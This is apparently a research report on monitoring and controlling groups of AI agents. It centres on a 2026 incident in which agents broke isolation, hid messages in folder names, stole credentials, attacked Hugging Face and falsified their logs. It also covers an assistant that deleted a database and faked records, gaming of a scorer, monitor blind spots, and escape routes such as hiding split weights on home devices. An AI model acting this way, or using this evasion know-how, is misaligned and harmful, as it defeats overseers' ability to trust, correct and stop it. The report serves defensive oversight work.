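A director has to choose goals, divide the work and follow progress, so an overseer who reads the director's transcript may learn the whole plan, but may learn very little from the workers' transcripts. In the espionage campaign that Anderson describes, each Claude agent's record would have shown a harmless-looking technical job.

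The one useful record may be false. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, then falsely said that nobody could restore the data. People eventually discovered the deception because they could compare the assistant's claims with a real database. A director early in a long plan might not yet have done anything that people could check.

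Peers have to exchange information to coordinate, and a larger group gives overseers more chances to notice something. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each agent that misbehaves. If its misses are independent, it has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of 700 agents, the number that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But the overseer might then deal with that agent and never learn about the other 699. Larger groups also produce more false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one agent in a thousand would produce about 30 false alarms in a test with 30,000 agents.

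### The warnings OpenAI had before 19 July

OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff and software noticed parts of the agents' activity several times before anyone understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note on what becomes a message board | None |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission | No wider response described |
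| 27 June | Security software detects systematic probing of the research network | Responders trace it to a hacking test and find the board, but the run continues |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the shared storage system unavailable | Responders find that agents had taken control of it, and they rebuild it |
| 7 July | No new alert | OpenAI restarts the hacking tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data was affected |
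| 19 July | Security software detects unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Responders investigate and begin stopping the tests |

Some of these signals came from single agents. Anyone who read the transcript of the agent seen in May could have learned that it was breaking its restrictions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning.

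Other signals were visible only across the group. Each agent was allowed to create folders in the shared storage, but thousands of folder names read together showed that the agents were using them to reply to one another. The combined load of many agents caused the outage of 4 July. When hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, each transcript showed one agent changing its plans, while a count of all the agents' connection attempts by destination would have shown a sudden rise in attempts to reach one company.

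By 27 June, responders had most of the information they needed, having linked the network probing to the hacking test and the message board. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The probing may have looked like a minor excess in a test that asked agents to hack something. A week later, responders concentrated on the damaged storage system. They repaired the flaws that agents had used and reported one to the software's maker, but the response leaders did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

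Hugging Face held another part of the record, and neither it nor OpenAI could see the whole attack from its own logs. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face recognized two of them as credentials it had already replaced after the break-in, and its own investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's storage system.

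OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert of 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems and came 68 days after the first note. Efforts to stop the tests began about five and a half hours after that alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security software that had issued the alert.

### Safeguards that OpenAI tested afterwards

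OpenAI's products use a safeguard called auto-review, in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent can carry it out. OpenAI had left auto-review out of the hacking tests. After the incident, it applied auto-review to some of the agents' transcripts and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company also says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Before July, OpenAI had used such monitoring mainly on internal coding work and less on research tests.

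These results are believable, because many of the actions were blatant and the agents wrote openly about them. But OpenAI calls the auto-review result preliminary, and it was testing its safeguards on an incident it already understood. It doesn't report how often the safeguards would have flagged agents that were doing nothing wrong. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

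Auto-review evaluates actions one at a time. That would probably have been enough in July, when individual agents were using stolen credentials and running code on another company's servers. It would be much less useful against a group of agents whose actions were harmless individually but harmful in combination.

### The cost of reading 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had six days to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. If the average transcript had five million tokens, a person reading full-time would need more than 150 years to finish them all. The investigators had AI analysts search the full set of transcripts twelve times for different kinds of behaviour. To make this possible, OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators estimate that the whole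 investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board.

OpenAI could easily afford this. Knowing which records to read was harder. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the agents' activity. The investigators didn't learn that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts until their third visit, when they had a much fuller set.

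The investigators also took a long time to recognize the most important director. The successor had given itself a name like the founder's, PHASEONE10841. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project. Messages were so compressed that the investigators could rarely understand one without knowing what its author had been doing at the time.

The AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, too much for three people to check. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also could not be sure that the analysts were honest, because the analysts ran on one of the models involved in the attack.

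Even so, the investigators eventually reconstructed much of what had happened. They picked 100 messages at random and asked an analyst to find out who had written each one. The analyst found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. Investigators can therefore get a fairly clear picture of a crowd's activity afterwards if they obtain nearly all the records and the records are genuine.

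The two reports are hard to reconcile on that last condition. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors read a different log from those transcripts.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

People cannot read this much text, so they will depend on AI monitors, and the cheapest monitor is often another copy of the model being watched. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models judged code and risky actions. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own previous step than when a user presented it in a new conversation.

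In one test, models judging code in a new conversation ranked a working program above a faulty one about 99% of the time. When they judged code in the same reply in which they wrote it, the figure fell to 89%. Telling a model that it had written something was not enough to produce this bias. A separate copy that has not seen the earlier conversation therefore avoids much of the bias, but a director that checks its own plan does not.

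A separate copy may still make the same mistakes as the agent it watches. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this. It starts from how often two models would agree by chance. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Let *c* be the share of questions on which they actually match and *e* the share expected by chance. Their similarity is then

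*κ* = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Two such models that match on 91% of questions score 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues refined this formula to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

Across 130 models, the refined measure showed that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. In another test, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain this.

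Using models from different developers still helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or used the same basic design. But a more recent test suggests that errors can overlap heavily even between developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

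Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. Both will miss 1% of those actions if their misses are independent, and 5.5% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Correlation also weakens the advantage of monitoring many agents, because a monitor that fails to recognize a certain kind of misconduct will probably miss it in all 700 agents.

Overseers may make better use of several monitors by investigating whenever any one of them raises an alarm than by having them vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Nobody taking an exam knows which model to believe when they disagree, but overseers can investigate. Acting on every alarm should catch more misconduct but also produce more false alarms.

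Most of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. Judging whether an agent is misbehaving is a different task, and models that make the same mistakes about Colombian law might still notice different things in an agent's transcript.

### Watching the group as well as its members

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. This would have worked well in July, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and any communication between them was a warning sign. Elsewhere, the amount of traffic means little. For example, the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent millions of messages with OpenAI's approval. Overseers of such a team would need to know which agents should be in contact and what they should be discussing.

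OpenAI plans to treat unauthorized coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as a reason to escalate an incident. This rule would have applied to what responders found on 27 June. It would not help when AIs coordinate without messages, as Anthropic's selling agents did when they read a public price list and matched one another's prices.

Overseers also need to know which agent did what. Before the rebuild in July, many of OpenAI's agents used the same credential for the storage system, so the credential alone did not show which agent had made a request. On the board, agents chose their own names, and the investigators were unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent until they had the fuller set of transcripts. If operators gave every agent an identity the agent could not change and recorded that identity with every request, they could see when hundreds of agents began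 taking assignments from one source. This would be most useful for spotting a director that nobody had appointed. If agents worked across several companies, those companies would have to recognize one another's agent identities and share some of their logs.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed to warn of attacks early. The method separates indicators, the things to watch for, from indications, the evidence that those things are happening. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

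They also propose a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that support the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
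| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The alerts of 27 June and 19 July fit the indicator for acquiring resources, which overseers can detect through unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests. But if OpenAI had applied the scale to this incident alone, it would have had little warning. On 27 June, it knew only of misbehaviour inside a test, which is level 1. Two weeks later, agents were working together to escape controls, taking credentials and disguising malicious changes to Hugging Face's code, which fits much of the description of level 4.

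The indicators also mostly describe one AI at a time. Groups come up under manipulation, which includes coordinating with other AIs to escape controls, and under deception, which includes misleading people consistently across several copies of an AI. The number of agents in unapproved contact and the share of them working on the same unapproved target would be useful additions.

### Early detection and later understanding

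A crowd of AIs that communicate is probably easier to detect early than a single director. The crowd needs a channel, its members make mistakes separately, and their combined activity can strain the systems they use. The July agents produced visible signs for weeks. This advantage disappears if the AIs can coordinate without exchanging messages, and an overseer benefits only if the people who see different signs compare them.

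A directed group should be easier to understand afterwards, because its director's reasoning shows what the orders were for. But the record must be honest and readable, unlike the shared memory of Agent-4's copies in *AI 2027*. A mixed group like the one in July is harder to reconstruct than a strict hierarchy. Someone reading only the successor's transcript would have learned a lot about the efforts to fool the scorer but missed most of the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents led.

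Nobody has measured these differences by giving the same forbidden but harmless project to a directed group and a group of peers, then comparing how soon monitors notice and how much investigators can reconstruct on a fixed budget. Nobody knows how often monitors from different developers miss the same misconduct by agents, either. The known incidents are also a biased sample, since people learn only about the groups they detect. The July agents made little effort to hide from humans, so how quickly OpenAI could have caught them is weak evidence of how quickly overseers could catch a group that tried to hide.

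## Which safeguards work against which arrangement

An alarm helps only if someone can act on it. Developers can respond by halting the AIs, separating them, limiting what they do or changing how they behave. Each safeguard depends on a feature of the group, such as where it runs, who gives the orders or whether its members share weights. Most also require the developer to control the machines the AIs run on.

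### Halting every copy at once

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company contains its models from training to release. The company's fastest safeguard is a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A job has to keep requesting output from the servers that run the model, so the servers can stop it by refusing a request. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains, the monitoring software sends Control Room the ID of a job to stop, and the servers refuse that job's next request. This takes effect after a short delay because the servers store permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works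 again.

If each agent writes 100 tokens a second, 1,200 agents could still write about 4 million tokens in 35 seconds. But people can take far longer than the switch to stop a job. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how, on 20 September, an agent got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours.

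To shorten such delays, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on a system that ends a test when nobody answers the alert. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends this burden of proof to restarts. It proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In July, by contrast, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests the day after rebuilding the storage system.

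A central halt works equally well against a director, its copies or a leaderless crowd if they all run on the developer's machines and the developer knows about all of them. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every job that used the main model's family. Six days later, they found another saved version still in light use.

Halting a model also doesn't stop the programs it has installed. On Hugging Face's servers, the July agents had installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds. Inside OpenAI, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

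The European Union has been able to order a model withdrawn from its market since August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. Such an order would stop European sales, but it probably would not stop a company from running copies for its own use in another country.

### Isolating agents from one another

The July agents ran in separate sandboxes, but a shared storage system was enough to let them make contact with each other. OpenAI has since removed that system from the agents' environment. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, runs risky code inside virtual machines, and restricts network traffic at each machine and around the whole cluster.

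Several layers of safeguards help only if they fail separately. If each of three layers has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if agents can reach the same faulty service through all three, the chance rises to that of the service failing.

OpenAI tests its isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. The tests may have missed other holes. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

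Isolation is most useful against loosely coordinated copies, because they can't form a group without finding one another. But it can't stop them from making the same choice separately.

Developers want some agents to cooperate, so they may have to isolate teams instead of individuals. If 10,000 agents can all contact one another, they have about 50 million possible links. Splitting them into 100 separate teams of 100 reduces that to 495,000, and an agent with a dangerous idea can pass it to only 99 others, but teams can't easily reuse one another's discoveries.

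### Removing coordinators

Removing a director works best if its workers can't replace it. They may be unable to if the director runs on a much stronger model than they do, or if it alone holds the plan and the passwords. In a strict hierarchy where the workers don't know the plan, removing the director would leave each worker with a harmless-looking task and nobody to report to.

Copies of one model can replace a director more easily, since any copy with the director's notes could do its job. Responders would need to stop the director, seize its notes, cancel its passwords and close its channels all at the same time. In a group with several layers, removing only the top agent would leave the directors of lower branches in place.

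The July incident doesn't settle how well removing coordinators works, because many ordinary members stopped along with them. But the successor sent only about a tenth of the assignments while it was active, so removing it alone would have left most assignments in place. This safeguard doesn't apply to many AIs that follow no common plan, because they have no coordinator to remove.

### Verified identities and approved channels

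If each agent had its own credential, operators could let only approved directors send orders and limit each director to a single project. Agents could then ignore instructions from unknown senders, and responders could cut off one agent without disturbing the rest.

Restricting access to a shared system works only if every route into the system enforces the restriction. OpenAI stopped giving new jobs a shared credential for its storage system on 5 and 6 July, but two days later agents rebuilt their message board by creating folders through a route that required no login. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the storage system used to sign administrator passes. They used it to forge a pass, which the system accepted.

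Agent identities work well in groups of peers, where an unknown agent might become a director. They do little against an appointed director with bad goals, because its orders carry a valid signature. Restricting agents to approved channels has a similar weakness, since agents can hide messages in ordinary work, as the July agents did with folder names. When agents belong to different companies, those companies also need a common identity standard, or an outsider can pose as a customer's assistant.

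### Circuit breakers and rate limits

A circuit breaker for AI agents could stop them automatically when they open too many outside connections, create new accounts or spend too much money. US stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall rapidly, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a reading passes its safe limit. A rate limit is a milder safeguard that caps how much agents can do in a given time.

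Limits on each agent can still allow too much activity by a large group. If one agent may open 100 outside connections an hour, 1,200 agents may open 120,000. Operators therefore also need limits on the group's total activity and on how many agents contact the same target. For example, a rule that halted the tests once 50 agents had contacted one company within an hour might have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face, whoever was leading it. But the rule might also have failed, because agents sent some requests through other websites, which could have hidden the destination.

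Circuit breakers work best against fast chain reactions among many AIs. They are weak against a patient system that stays below the limit that triggers them, and against slow drift, which involves no sudden change to trip them.

A circuit breaker can also encourage the rush it is meant to stop. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it the same week, after it closed the market twice in four days. Many observers blamed the rule for making investors sell before trading stopped. An influence-seeking AI that expected a halt might likewise seize what it could before the halt took effect.

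### Distrusting peers and mixing models

OpenAI plans to train its agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels. An agent with this training would treat a peer's message as information and check any request against its own task. This should limit the spread of bad instructions and make it harder for an agent to become a director without approval.

It might have made only a modest difference in July, when most agents seem to have joined the attack because it looked useful to them. Training agents to stay within their task would address that motive more directly.

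Too much distrust between agents could also do harm. One July agent gave up a plan to deceive a researcher because a peer vetoed it, and an agent that distrusted its peers might have ignored the veto. It may be best to train agents to accept a peer's request to stop but to check carefully before acting on a request to start something new. A malicious peer could then waste the group's time by halting its work, but this is usually less serious than leading the group into an attack. Approved teams also need an exception for orders from a verified director, so this safeguard depends on reliable identity checks.

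Using different models for different roles defends against shared blind spots. One model might write code, a second review it and a third monitor them both. Variety matters most where one AI checks another, because a single flawed reviewer could approve the same sabotage from ten different models.

Models from the same developer may be too similar to catch one another's misconduct reliably. Three OpenAI models took part in the unauthorized activity in July, including one from the same family as the later Astra. Even models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so operators should test how often both models in a proposed pair miss the same misconduct before relying on the pair. A weaker model from another company may also overlook problems that a copy of the worker would catch.

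### One flaw in every copy, and one correction

If training teaches a model to cheat, all its copies will tend to cheat, but successfully retraining the model will correct every copy that loads the new weights. The developer can therefore correct 1,200 copies with one new file, whereas 1,200 agents built on 20 models might need 20 corrections, each with its own tests.

The developer must still find everything that inherited the flaw. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and the models derived from it. Corrected copies might return to the old behavior if they found notes, passwords and programs that earlier copies had left for them. A bad correction would also reach every copy, so a developer may want to test a correction on a few copies first, although the rest would keep the original flaw for longer.

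All this requires the developer to keep control of the copies, so protecting the weights is especially valuable. OpenAI moved the saved versions of the main model to restricted storage, deleted the copies elsewhere and began changing their encryption keys.

Developers can also limit how fast data leaves a building. A one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large model's weights, takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second but about nine days at 10 megabits per second. The limit has to cover all outgoing traffic, since a group could split the file and send the parts separately. The July agents did this on a small scale when they encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them separately.

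RAND has published security levels for model weights, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that no equivalent framework covers AIs that try to steal data from within. Even perfect protection would only keep an AI on machines where people can halt it. A rogue group could still use its tools to do harm from those machines, as the July agents did. Weight protection also does nothing for models whose developers let anyone download them.

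### When copies run outside their developer's control

A developer may be unable to halt or correct a copy of its model that runs on somebody else's computers. People already run downloadable models this way, and an AI might copy itself to such computers.

Researchers have tested parts of this ability for several years. In 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave two downloadable models access to a computer that held their weights and told them to replicate. One model started a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and the other did so in 90%. The following year, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench divided replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, starting a copy and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 kinds of task. The tested models could rent cloud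 computers and extract poorly protected weights, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last.

Those models are now several generations old. The agents in July got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, found passwords online and ran programs on other companies' servers. They broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was already running on its servers, so they did not need to pass an identity check there.

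In late 2026, the leading models seem to have most of the skills they would need to replicate. However, OpenAI's account of the incident does not mention any agent stealing its own weights. The hardest steps for a closed model are probably getting its large, well-guarded weights file out and then keeping expensive chips running while people search for them. A downloadable model can skip the theft, but the best ones are some months behind the leaders.

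Speed matters because an escaped AI is easiest to stop while it still depends on a few machines. If its copies double every day, responders must remove more than half of them each day to shrink the population. A single missed copy could grow to about a million in 20 days if there were enough computers to run them.

Vermeer's 2025 analysis for RAND evaluated drastic technical measures against a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* considers where the same measures would fit in a response.

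| Option | What it would do | Side effects | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Damage electronics and power grids with an electromagnetic pulse | Widespread loss of power, medical care, food and water | Each explosion covers a limited area, and shielded machines may survive |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop copies from communicating and spreading | Severe disruption to supply chains, payments and emergency services | A complete global shutdown would be very difficult, and copies could continue locally |
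| "Digital vermin" | Fill computers with simple AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for resources | The programs would also burden ordinary users' machines | Vermeer was unsure that they could compete successfully |
| A "hunter/killer" AI | Search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them | The hunter might itself escape control | It would probably need as much freedom as the AI it hunted |

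The drastic options disable infrastructure that people and AIs both use. This makes them very destructive, but it also means they don't depend on finding a leader, so they could affect a crowd of AIs as well as a single system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests using the two AI tools mainly after a shutdown has contained the threat, because the tools can't quickly cut off a rogue AI's power or network.

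Containment may not last. An AI could hide pieces of its weights on home computers, along with a small program that reads the news. A terabyte of weights, split into one-gigabyte pieces, would fit on a thousand devices. When people restored the networks, the program would reassemble the weights and start the AI again. Replacing the affected equipment would be the most reliable remedy, but people would be tempted to switch the old machines back on if the AI seemed to be gone.

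Some precautions would make such measures less necessary or less harmful. Robots could carry hardware that stops them unless they regularly receive a coded authorization from people. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass through a computer. Reserves of food and medicine would make an emergency shutdown easier to survive, which might make leaders more willing to order one in time.

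### Accidents, adversaries and who leads them

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends circuit breakers for accidents and escalating measures for adversaries. A circuit breaker automatically separates systems that are affecting one another too quickly, and resets once people have dealt with the cause. Someone must authorize escalating measures, which stay in place until people have verified that the AI is no longer a threat. These measures might begin with isolating one system and, in the most extreme case, end with shutting down power across whole regions.

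Circuit breakers work better against accidents than against adversaries, because an accident stops once people break the connections driving it, while an adversary adapts. They are also politically easier to introduce, since markets and power grids already have them. Automatic rules are a poor way to trigger the most drastic shutdowns, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

The distinction between accidents and adversaries does not match the one between crowds and directors, so breakers cannot simply be assigned to crowds and escalation to directors. The framework counts a swarm of self-replicating agents as an adversary even if none of them leads the rest. Christiano's influence-seeking AIs would also be adversaries, although they might never communicate with each other. But a well-meaning director could cause an accident by giving 1,000 workers the same mistaken instruction.

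The July group fits both categories. It formed because of a shared service and impossible tasks, and the framework lists unplanned coordination among accidental causes. But its members deliberately got around their restrictions, and after OpenAI wiped their notes and closed the routes they had used, they found new ones within three days. They would probably also have found new routes if a simple breaker had only disconnected the old message board.

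Responders could test for this difference by using the least disruptive breaker first and watching what happened. If the activity stopped, they could repair the cause and restart carefully, but if the AIs looked for a way around the breaker, responders should escalate. A capable adversary might respond to the first interruption by hiding, so responders would need to keep monitoring after the activity appeared to stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* acknowledges that telling the two cases apart in practice still needs work, and that no country could manage a widely distributed incident alone.

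### Where safeguards conflict

Central control helps people stop a large group of AIs, but an AI that took over the controls could cancel orders to halt or cut off the AIs monitoring it. This concern is realistic because the July agents obtained administrator access and read the security software's credentials. OpenAI's rule that a broken Control Room stops everything removes one reason to attack it, but also means that a single failure could interrupt all of the company's frontier research. Developers could further reduce the risk from an AI taking over the controls by letting any of several people order a halt while requiring more than one to approve a restart.

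Spreading advanced AI across several developers avoids relying on one company's controls, and one developer may notice an attack that another has missed. But an AI might escape from any of them. If each developer had an independent 5% chance of a serious escape in a year, the chance of at least one escape would be 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 40% with ten. Whether the extra developers were worth having would depend on whether the other developers could contain an escape in time.

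More than one developer has already had failures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organizations during tests. Outside testers add more weak points. OpenAI has disclosed that a setup error at Irregular, a company that tests its models, gave models access to the public internet during tests that were supposed to be offline.

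Competition also makes safeguards harder to keep in place. eWeek reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring increases its computing needs by 20% during development. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to build a more capable model, so the safeguard is more likely to last if every developer must adopt it.

The table rates how much each safeguard could do against each arrangement if it worked as intended. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has compared the safeguards experimentally across all five arrangements. They assume that the AIs run on machines their developers control. A developer cannot halt or correct escaped copies itself, so people must rely on whoever controls the computers, networks and power that the copies use.

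| Safeguard | One system in one data centre | One system directing many copies | Loosely coordinated copies of one model | Agents built on different developers' models | Many AIs with no common plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central halt | High | High | High | Some, if every developer acts | Little |
| Isolation | High | High | High, except when copies act alike without contact | Some | Some |
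| Removing coordinators | Same as a halt | High, if the copies can't replace the director | Some | Some | None |
| Verified identities and approved channels | Little | Little | High | Some, with a common standard | Little |
| Circuit breakers and rate limits | Some | Some | Some | Some | High for fast failures, little for slow drift |
| Training agents to distrust peers | None | Little | Some | Some | Little |
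| Different models for different roles | Some | Some | Some | Little, since they already differ | Little |
| Protecting weights | High against escape | High against escape | High against escape | Limited by the least secure developer | Little |
| Several developers | Some, if rivals respond in time | Some, if rivals respond in time | Some, if rivals respond in time | Little, if the agents already cooperate | May make matters worse |
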